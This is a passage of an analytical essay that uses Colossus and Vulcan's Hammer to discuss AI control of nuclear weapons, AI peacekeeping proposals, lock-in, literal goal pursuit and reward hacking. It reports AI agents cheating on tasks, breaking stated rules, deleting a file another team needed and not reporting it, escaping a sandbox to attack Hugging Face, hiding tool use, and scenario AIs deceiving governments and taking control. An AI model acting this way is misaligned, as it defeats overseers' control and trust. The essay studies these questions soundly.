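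The experiments support the claim that a government could gain something by automating a nuclear threat, so building Colossus was not necessarily stupid. They don't show that any government would accept the risk, and Schwartz and Horowitz say that their results are no reason to adopt such systems. In the experiments' scenario, Putin also uses the threat to protect a conquest, while Colossus in the film is supposed to deter an attack. Even scholars who doubt that nuclear threats are much use for coercion accept that a threat to retaliate against a direct attack is credible, so automating that threat adds less.

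Handing control to a machine might add more to the President's promise to defend the "free world". Charles de Gaulle, the French president, doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris", and a machine with orders to defend both cities would not have an American president's reasons to hesitate. But the machine in the experiments only does what Putin has announced. The participants never had to consider a machine that might make its own demands, so the results cannot show whether a government would still benefit from the threat if it had to fear the machine too.

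### Human control of nuclear weapons in late 2026

Several nuclear powers have promised not to give up control of their nuclear weapons as the governments in *Colossus* do. France, Britain and the United States committed in 2022 to keeping human control over critical actions in the use of nuclear weapons, according to *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024 (quoted in Saltini and Pan, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, 2024).

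These are political statements, and governments have not agreed on what the statements require. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about national positions or what "human control" means. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, called the progress since 2024 "modest". They added that the Pentagon did not consider putting AI into nuclear operations a priority and was more interested in using it for planning, intelligence and office work.

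American early-warning systems are still only partly automated. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. The Pentagon is looking at AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi thinks this could help operators rule out false alarms, but warns that a system able to detect a launch may not understand the political situation well enough to judge whether the launch is a real threat.

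In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a meeting in Shenzhen, and their governments described the talks differently. In a television interview the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called on the two countries to make sure that AI always remains under human control, but it doesn't mention military uses or an agreement about them.

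Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement because it applies to all major military operations, but neither account mentions nuclear weapons specifically. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI around the time of the meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). At the end of November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The two countries have made more practical progress on communication, agreeing in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

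Both novels show why "human involvement" is a weak standard. Human crews retarget the missiles for Colossus, and human officials carry out Vulcan 3's policies, but none of them is in control. Modern officers could be in a milder version of the same position if all their information came from an AI system and they had a few minutes to approve its advice. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that commanders may have to choose from an algorithm's menu of options, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine over their own judgement. He calls for a formal and ideally binding commitment to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also suggests automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and ending plans that depend on prompt retaliation, to give people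 more time to decide.

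## The view that the machine's peace may be worth its price

By the end of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, no government can go to war unless the machine allows it. In Sci-fi Interfaces' *Report Card*, Noessel complains that nobody in the film gives the machine any credit for this. He thinks viewers are meant to see it as just another brutal dictator, but he points out that soldiers will no longer die in wars, the danger of nuclear annihilation has gone, and countries can spend their military budgets on something better. He exaggerates the last benefit by putting military spending at 20% of American gross domestic product, when it was about 8% in 1970. He is right that the film never weighs the benefits against the deaths.

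### The best case for Colossus

Noessel's estimate that wars have killed between 150 million and 1 billion people covers all of history, but Colossus could only prevent future deaths, so it is fairer to compare its victims with the people who would die in future wars. Spread over 5,000 years, Noessel's range comes to between 30,000 and 200,000 deaths a year. If the machine killed 10,000 people and then ended war completely, it would save as many lives as it had taken in about four months at the lower rate, or three weeks at the higher one. These figures leave out nuclear war, and including it would make the case for the machine stronger. In the novel, where the machine also destroys Los Angeles, it would need between 15 and 100 years to make up for three million deaths.

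Neither the victims nor the survivors agreed to this exchange. In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Noessel replies that people already accept some harm without consent. An adult may snatch a toddler away from a busy road, doctors treat unconscious patients, and families step in when addiction makes a relative dangerous. He thinks a machine might see humanity in the same way, because people often fail to act on clear evidence. His example is climate change, where many governments and companies resist scientists' plain warnings.

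The comparison with the toddler is weak, because Colossus overrides everybody's judgement permanently and nobody can check its reasons, whereas doctors and families override one person's judgement for a limited time and other people can check whether they were right. Noessel accepts part of this. He says he is not defending authoritarianism, and that no human ruler could use his argument, because it applies only to a ruler with superhuman foresight, a superhuman ability to test plans and no selfish interests. On the ambition reading, Colossus fails the last condition. Noessel also criticises it for making demands and killing people who don't meet them, when it could have shown them its forecasts and explained why it had rejected the alternatives.

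### Hobbes's bargain

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people could rationally accept an absolute ruler to escape from war. Without a government, he thought, even a peaceable person has a reason to strike first, because anyone can kill anyone else and he can't be sure that his neighbour won't. This fear would keep people in a state of war even when nobody was fighting. To escape, they would agree with one another to obey a sovereign with enough power to frighten them all into keeping the peace. Hobbes thought this power had to be absolute, because if people could overrule the sovereign, they would be back to fighting over who was right.

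Nuclear-armed governments have similar reasons to strike first, as the early American doctrine of "prompt use" showed. Hobbes compared rival kings to gladiators, but he didn't conclude that they needed a ruler above them, because a king with hostile neighbours could still protect his subjects' livelihoods. Nuclear missiles undermine this reasoning, because if no government can protect its people from an attack, Hobbes's argument for a sovereign over individuals starts to apply to states as well.

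Hobbes described two ways of acquiring a sovereign. People may choose one because they fear each other, as the nations do when they hand policy to Vulcan 3. Or they may submit to a conqueror because they fear him, as Colossus demands when it tells the world to obey and live. Hobbes thought both kinds of submission were binding, so he would not have considered a promise to Colossus void just because people made it under threat. Most people today would disagree, since courts do not enforce contracts signed at gunpoint. Even Hobbes allowed people to resist a sovereign who was trying to kill them, and he thought they owed obedience only while the sovereign could protect them.

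John Locke objected in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that this bargain was like guarding against foxes and then agreeing to be "devoured by lions". Twentieth-century history gives his objection some support. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times as many as died in battle. Other scholars dispute his totals, but the worst killers were governments that nobody could restrain. Ending war would therefore not necessarily reduce violent deaths.

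Hobbes answered this worry by arguing that a king has a reason to keep his subjects prosperous, because his wealth and strength come from them. The same applies to Colossus as long as it needs people to build its machines and aim its missiles. If robots did that work, it would lose this reason to look after people.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) made a similar argument for a machine he thought people might need in reality. He expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments responded too slowly. He also expected a "Singularity", in which machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world, and nobody knew how to make that go well. He proposed building a moderately superhuman AI to keep order while people worked on the problem.

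The AI Nanny would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Goertzel wanted its programmed goals to include:

- keeping its original goals and not rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- stopping any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job
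- avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance
- listening to thoughtful people who believed it was misinterpreting its goals
- handing control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years

Goertzel hoped that an open, international and democratic process would choose the mandate, but he accepted that one party might install the machine without asking anyone else. Some of his first readers thought of *Colossus*. The Nanny would share Colossus's surveillance and its power to stop rivals, and people could not simply reprogram it. Unlike Colossus, it would have a time limit, a duty to listen and a reason to avoid doing what most people would hate.

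Goertzel made the proposal seriously but reluctantly. He called the idea "odious" and said he was issuing a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms. His defence was close to Hobbes's. Goertzel disliked government too, but thought that without it armed gangs would impose something worse. The journal article *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

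He was less convincing about whether anyone could build the Nanny safely. When asked about Omohundro's argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, he replied that it applied mainly to AIs competing with equals. But Omohundro's chess robot would resist being switched off even without rivals, and so might a Nanny ordered to keep control for up to 200 years.

According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably shares human values. In a reply to *LINK* (Althaus, 2011), a post about Goertzel's article, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the Nanny seemed even harder, because its builders would also have to make it carry out one specific wish. This undermines the proposal, since the Nanny was supposed to be the easier project. Goertzel could answer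 that his machine would not repeatedly redesign itself, so its builders would not have to keep its goals stable as it changed, but they would still have to give it the right goals.

### Consensus-1, the treaty-enforcing AI

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, includes a machine called Consensus-1 that resembles the merged machine in *Colossus*. In the scenario, an American company and a Chinese one race to build AI far more capable than any human. In both of its endings, the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace and design Consensus-1 together to enforce it.

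In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Consensus-1's first duty is to uphold the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it later receives. Factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with them while inspectors watch. The plan doesn't rely on trust, because a country that broke the agreement when 30% of its computers already ran the new AI would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its opponent's infrastructure. Once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, either country would have to win a civil war before it could attack the other.

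The humans approve the treaty but don't write the whole mandate, because in each version the AIs have added their own terms. Some of these AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In a third version, from the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), one of the misaligned AIs has escaped and gained influence over several governments.

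| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Two misaligned AIs | An AI loyal to its American masters and a misaligned Chinese one | An AI loyal to the United States and two misaligned ones |
| Public purpose | To help America, China and everyone else flourish | To enforce a peace treaty | To enforce an arms control treaty for AI |
| Hidden purpose | To serve the designers' own goals | To divide outer space between the designers | To divide outer space, with three quarters going to the misaligned AIs |
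| Result | It kills humanity in 2030 | Peace, then a world government under American control | Peace, then a world government led by America |

Consensus-1 differs from Colossus mainly in who decides its mandate. Colossus enlarges the task Forbin's team gives it, while Consensus-1 does what its designers, who are other machines, intended. In the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario, the American government knows about the secret terms and the Chinese government doesn't, so Consensus-1 helps one side deceive the other while enforcing the peace between them.

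None of these scenarios is a proposal. AI 2027 calls its slowdown ending "a forecast, not a recommendation", and its race ending is a warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, found the sudden treaty in the 2026 scenario a little too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the group's war games.

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out what the group does recommend. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually under an international deal.

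### Whether a machine would keep the peace

In an early test of how current AI behaves in international crises, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries, as described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Copies of the same model controlled all eight countries and chose actions ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes over two simulated weeks. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training gave this reason for a full nuclear attack: "I just want to have peace in the world."

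Those models are now several generations old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three later ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a longer game between two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and then secretly chose its actual move, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software simulated an accident by replacing a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

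| Share of games in which the model went at least this far | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers only three cases, and both of GPT-5.2's were accidents that made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about the fear of a first strike. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

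In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of them. A government that had watched only the games without deadlines would have thought the model was very restrained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that nobody yet has a way to verify that an advanced model will not cause a catastrophic escalation.

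These results count against leaving two rival AIs in charge of two arsenals, as when Colossus and Guardian are first switched on. They are weaker evidence about a single peacekeeper, because Payne's models were playing to win for one country and a merged machine has no opponent with missiles. The models' instructions may also matter a lot. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and investigates whether the cultural associations of another language could make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and non-proliferation, which are closer to a peacekeeper's work.

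One of Payne's findings does bear on Colossus. Opponents backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, and most of the few threats that worked came from players that had already carried one out. Colossus, too, is obeyed only after it has fired a missile. A ruler that depends on threats may have to keep killing people to be believed, adding to the deaths its peace requires. Human leaders may give in more readily than Payne's models, as the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did when he withdrew his missiles from Cuba in 1962.

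### Whether the Cold War needed a Colossus

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war or a machine dictator. In *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, Noessel concludes that Colossus's measures were unnecessary, though he says people made it "just barely". He credits public education, reason, some fearmongering, long diplomacy and Stanislav Petrov, who judged the Soviet missile warning of 1983 to be false.

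That last remark weakens his conclusion, since people can survive a very dangerous period by luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year for 45 years, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 64%. At 0.1% a year it would have been about 96%, and at 5% about 10%. Survival makes the 5% figure less likely, but it hardly helps to choose between 0.1% and 1%. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban crisis alone at between one in three and even.

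Noessel's point also applies only to nuclear war. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed several million people, and a machine that prevented all war would have prevented those too.

Even if the danger was high, coercion was justified only if nothing milder would have worked. American and Soviet leaders set up a direct communications link in 1963, began to limit their missiles by treaty in 1972 and agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of them. Once the computers in *Colossus* were in constant contact, they could have done even more, by telling each government what the other's forces were doing and shooting down any missile that either side launched. This would have removed much of the fear of a surprise attack without forcing anyone to obey them. Colossus never tries this, so its claim that the killing was necessary remains untested.

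### A mandate that nobody can correct

Human dictatorships end for reasons that might not apply to a machine. Dictators die, their successors want different things, officials rebel and foreign armies invade. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, could remove these causes of change.

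They argued that an institution's goals need not change as people's do, because computers can copy a set of goals exactly, store the copies in many places and use them to correct errors. AI officials and soldiers built to serve those goals would not rebel. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could probably pursue the same goals for millions of years. The argument assumes that somebody has learned to give AI reliable goals, and it addresses only whether lock-in is technically possible, not whether it is likely or desirable.

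Lock-in would preserve a good rule as well as a bad one, and permanent peace would be a great benefit. But a mistake in the rule would also be permanent. If a flaw kills 1,000 people a year and people repeal the rule after 20 years, 20,000 die. If the rule lasts 1,000 years, a million die. The longer a mandate will last, the more certain its writers need to be that it is right, even though they can know less about the world it will govern.

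Noessel considers what the rule of "no war" would mean if hostile aliens arrived. After thousands of years of enforced peace, people might have forgotten how to fight, and the machine might stop them from relearning. He allows that Colossus could treat defence against aliens as part of its task and prepare for it. In Jones's sequels, Colossus does prepare for a danger from space, and people leave the Earth defenceless by shutting it down.

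The rule could also go wrong without any aliens. Suppose a local government under the machine's rule starts to massacre a minority, and the victims take up arms. If "war" includes rebellion, the machine must disarm them. If "war" also includes the massacre, the machine must supervise how every government treats its people, which is far more power than the people who wrote the rule may have intended to give it. If people could amend the rule, they would debate which meaning to choose, but under lock-in the machine's first interpretation would stand.

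Finnveden and his colleagues suggested that an institution could handle unforeseen cases by consulting preserved minds, human or artificial, that understood what its founders had meant. Colossus could do something similar much more easily, because it keeps its designer, Forbin, alive. But it uses him as an intermediary and does not treat him as an authority on what "prevent war" was supposed to mean.

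The AI Nanny's 200-year limit is a better safeguard, because handing over power would be one of the machine's own goals. But Goertzel admitted that the Nanny might misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded about misinterpretation. He also imagined somebody discovering a fatal flaw soon after it was switched on, and his only reply was "Oops." The limit could also keep the Nanny in power after it stopped being useful. If people learned to build a friendly superintelligence after 20 years, they might have to wait another 180 to use it.

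Consensus-1 has no such limit. As with Vulcan 3, there is good reason to stop any single country from overruling it, but the countries together could have kept a right to amend the treaty. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the AIs that design the enforcer have a strong reason to leave that right out, because people who could change the treaty might also cancel the secret division of space.

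## Whether a capable machine would take its mandate literally

People would have less need to amend a machine's mandate if they could trust it to do what they meant. Colossus interprets its limits narrowly but its powers broadly, so it only partly fits the stories' reputation as warnings about computers that follow orders to the letter. Outside fiction, researchers have argued for years about whether a powerful machine could be so literal, and they can now test some of their arguments on real machines.

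### The objection: a clever machine would know better

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) argued that the idea of a capable machine taking its mandate literally is incoherent. The title comes from a warning by the psychologist Gary Marcus that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In a version by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest "sitting quietly in jars". Richard Loosemore remarked that most people would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed this, yet Muehlhauser called a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

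Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about an imaginary AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and then fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. He objected that this would require a machine clever enough to control the galaxy that still couldn't tell a picture from a face.

Loosemore's argument has four steps:

1. A machine that nobody could stop would have to be highly intelligent.
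2. An intelligent machine would know that its own reasoning can fail, because its concepts are vague, its information goes out of date and it has to cut long calculations short.
3. When its makers protest that a plan is the opposite of what they meant, they give it strong evidence that its reasoning has failed.
4. An intelligent machine does not ignore strong evidence of its own mistakes.

It follows that a machine clever enough to take over would give up the plan once its makers objected.

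Loosemore argued that the disaster scenarios work only if the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he named the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". As evidence that people made this assumption, he quoted Muehlhauser and Louie Helm on an imaginary "Golem Genie", which "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". He also imagined the programmers telling their machine that the dopamine drip resulted from a design error, and wrote that the scenario makes sense only if the machine replies "I don't care."

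### The reply: knowing is not caring

The people Loosemore was criticising did not find that answer absurd. In a 2011 passage he quotes, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that even competent programmers imagine a "ghost-in-the-machine" that reads the machine's code and corrects its makers' mistakes. But the code makes the machine's decisions, and there is no second mind behind it to disapprove. Like the genie in the folk-tale version, the machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still not act on it.

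The full reply also has four steps:

1. To know what people meant is to have accurate beliefs about them.
2. A machine uses its beliefs to work out how to reach its goal, and they do not tell it which goal to have.
3. Its makers have to give it a goal before it is clever enough to point out their mistakes, so they may give it the wrong one.
4. Unless that goal already gives weight to what they meant, finding out what they meant only helps the machine to predict them.

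A machine could therefore understand perfectly what its makers intended and follow its mandate literally anyway. People do this too. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls may know that the company wants satisfied customers and still hurry them off the line.

### Where the arguments part

Both sides accept that a superintelligent machine would understand its makers. They disagree about Loosemore's third step, which depends on what counts as a mistake. Suppose Forbin objects to clearing the people off Crete. If the machine's goal is to do what its makers had in mind when they said "prevent war", his objection is evidence that it is failing. If its goal is to keep the number of wars at zero, his objection is evidence only that he is unhappy and might try sabotage. In the film, the machine foresees his hostility and tells him that he will come to love it. It already understands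 him, and being more intelligent would not give it a reason to stop.

The argument is therefore about which kind of goal engineers will manage to build. Loosemore suggested adding "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had thought this an extremely good idea, but worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so they approved of everything. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains without checking first.

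He was right about that example, since a strict duty to ask first would rule out the rewiring. But a machine could influence the answer in milder ways. In *Vulcan's Hammer*, Jason Dill steers Vulcan 3 for more than a year just by choosing what information it receives, and a machine could do the same to its supervisors. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a similar problem with an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The device has a regret button and is built to avoid almost any future in which the user presses it. A burning beam falls and kills the user before they can reach the button. The device understands nothing, so it cannot show what an intelligent machine would do, but it does show how a machine can satisfy a safeguard without protecting the user.

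Loosemore's most optimistic claim was that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to be safe. Loosemore put this more cautiously in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a version of the paper posted online, saying that the machine would become "less unstable, and (probably) safer". The machine would need a motive to make even that change, and by the logic of instrumental convergence, a machine whose goal was to keep the number of wars at zero would have reason to reject a redesign that let people overrule it.

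One reader replied to Loosemore that the dopamine drip and the smiles were only illustrations, and that designers can't expect to foresee every disaster, even if they can guard against the ones they do foresee. This is a fair defence of the general worry, though it leaves open how common such failures would be.

### Machines without a written mandate

Loosemore had a better case when he wrote about how the machines would work. He thought the scenarios assumed an AI that reasons in formal logic from explicit statements of its goals. He contrasted this with a system of many simple elements that adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once, so that context affects everything the system does. He pointed out that nobody had built a machine of the logical kind with anything like general human competence, while about seven billion people were examples of the other kind.

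Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are much closer to his second kind. They contain no line of code where an engineer could read "prevent war". *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how they get their aims instead. Developers first train a network on enormous amounts of text until it can imitate the patterns in human language and reasoning. The text teaches it a great deal about what people mean, but also exposes it to cheating and deception and, some researchers fear, to stories about machines that take over. Developers then use feedback to make helpful-looking answers more likely. On tasks such as programming, an automatic test can replace the human judge, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour passes the test.

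A written instruction usually comes after training, when somebody uses the model. Developers may also write principles and train the model to follow them, but these affect the model only through the habits that training produces. A model can behave badly because an instruction was badly worded, or because training taught it something nobody asked for.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (MIRI, 2026) describes an odd example of the second kind of fault. OpenAI trained a model using an automatic scorer that happened to give higher marks to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train further models, and several of them became fixated on creatures. Rewriting the instructions might have hidden the habit, but the cause was in the scoring. Colossus's builders could at least have reread their directive to look for the mistake,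 but developers of a trained model have to work out from its behaviour what it has learned to aim at. This makes it harder to follow Wiener's advice to give a machine the purpose people really want.

Training also weakens the third step of the reply to Loosemore. A language model learns what people mean before developers shape its aims, so the developers can refer to ideas it already has, such as honesty or permission. This works well in everyday use. A person who asks a chatbot to make a shopping list cheaper does not get back an empty list, even though an empty list would cost the least.

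*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* adds that an AI following instructions safely leaves more room for error than one pursuing a distant outcome as hard as it can. A very powerful system that pursued even a slightly flawed outcome without limit could cause a disaster. But if a system mainly aims to carry out requests within the limits people set, nobody has to describe a perfect future for it. By this standard, Colossus's main design fault is having an outcome to achieve at all.

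### Asking a model about fictional dilemmas

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) tried to measure how much a modern model's choices differ from those of machines in fiction. They had a language model list moments in 824 films, television programmes, novels and scientific books at which an AI or robot made an important decision. For each moment, the model wrote a question describing the situation without the characters' names, then listed the original decision and several alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. The model worked from memory and made some mistakes, such as stating that Skynet in *The Terminator* attacks humanity to save the planet, when it does so to save itself.

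Three people then judged 264 answers to 51 of the questions. Those questions came from six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* but not *Colossus* or *Vulcan's Hammer*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three judges agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time, although that figure rests on at most 51 decisions. Answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time.

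Sermanet and colleagues also gave the model written principles, which they called constitutions. In a harder version of the test, they told it to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Principles given to the model | Agreement with people | Agreement when told to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 91.0% | 70.9% |
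| The Three Laws after a model revised them once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules drawn from science fiction, revised ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Without the swap, the best result was a drop from 39 wrong answers to 8. Some of this improvement may have come from adding principles, which changed the task from judging whether an action was desirable to judging whether it broke a rule, usually an easier question.

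The second row of the table is the most relevant to the stories because its mandate is one short sentence. That mandate worked well with a model that already shared most people's judgements, and badly with one whose judgements the researchers had inverted. The 128 rules held up much better because many of them left less to interpretation, but they were more than 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. A short mandate therefore depends heavily on what the machine already values, and Colossus's builders never seem to have checked that.

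The model also did well on the classic example of a literal machine, an AI built to make paperclips that could turn everything, including people, into paperclips. It approved of the AI stopping to ask its makers for clarification and rejected turning the planet into paperclips. Sermanet and colleagues used the term "Paperclip Paradox" for the idea that an AI that makes such trivial mistakes about its orders may be powerful in some narrow way but is unlikely to be broadly powerful. This conclusion, which their data support, is close to Loosemore's.

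The data support the part about understanding. But the test only required the model to identify acceptable actions, so it shows little about what the model would do if it were running the factory. Sermanet and colleagues also thought their results challenged Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. That thesis concerns which combinations are possible, and one well-behaved model does not show that other combinations are impossible. The model's training data also probably included discussions of many of these stories and of what readers thought of the machines.

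Misread orders are less common in fiction than their reputation suggests. A separate analysis used a language model to identify the reasons behind bad decisions in 783 works. "Misinterpretation of directives" was the most common reason, but at only 14.8%. "Utilitarian calculation" was next at 14.6%, and it describes Colossus's speech justifying the killing of thousands to save millions at least as well as "misinterpretation" does.

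### What agents do when a shortcut is available

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. AI researchers often call it "reward hacking", which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes as passing a task's checks while violating its intent. Tests for it give better evidence of a model's motivation than a questionnaire can, because the model has to act.

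In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

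| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures are too imprecise for small gaps between models to mean much. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the highest and lowest figures is far too large to be chance, which counts against any general claim that capable machines cheat or that they don't.

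One of Gray Swan's examples looks very much like literal goal pursuit. An agent had to free space in file storage that several teams shared. It freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting what it had done. Faisal doesn't say whether the agent knew the file was in use, so it may have misunderstood the situation, or understood it and deleted the file anyway.

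A British government study gives better evidence on that point. The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests, in which models try to break into practice systems under stated rules. It defined cheating as any action that went outside the permitted scope or that the rules explicitly banned. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Another AI model reviewed each record of reasoning and actions, and AISI treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

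All five frontier AI models that the UK tested for cheating did cheat, and when asked about it afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

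The reply to Loosemore would predict GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. The model evidently understood the rule well enough to worry about breaking it, but broke it anyway. The models' answers afterwards are harder to interpret, since a model that denies doing wrong may have misunderstood the rule or may be defending itself. In either case, the models were not taking their instructions literally, because a machine that did so would have obeyed a written ban. They behaved more as if the score were the goal and the rules were obstacles, much as Colossus treats the people in its way.

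Cheating can also spread beyond the test. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Colossus and Guardian likewise find a way to cooperate though their makers meant to keep them apart. The OpenAI agents had no mandate to govern, but they broke into another company's computers in pursuit of a test score.

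### Whether better wording would help

If the fault lay mainly in the wording of orders, clearer orders should fix it, and sometimes they do. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) describes telling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that he was testing its ability to beat the best chess programs, while leaving a chess engine within its reach. The model used the engine in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and did not mention the engine in its final report. Hoang thought "your ability" was ambiguous for a model trained to use tools, so he added a definition saying that the moves had to come from its own thinking. The model then played five more games without the engine and lost.

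Five games is a small sample, but the earlier result was 20 out of 20, so the change is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that some apparent cheating is a reasonable reading of a vague request, but it does not explain why the model never mentioned the engine.

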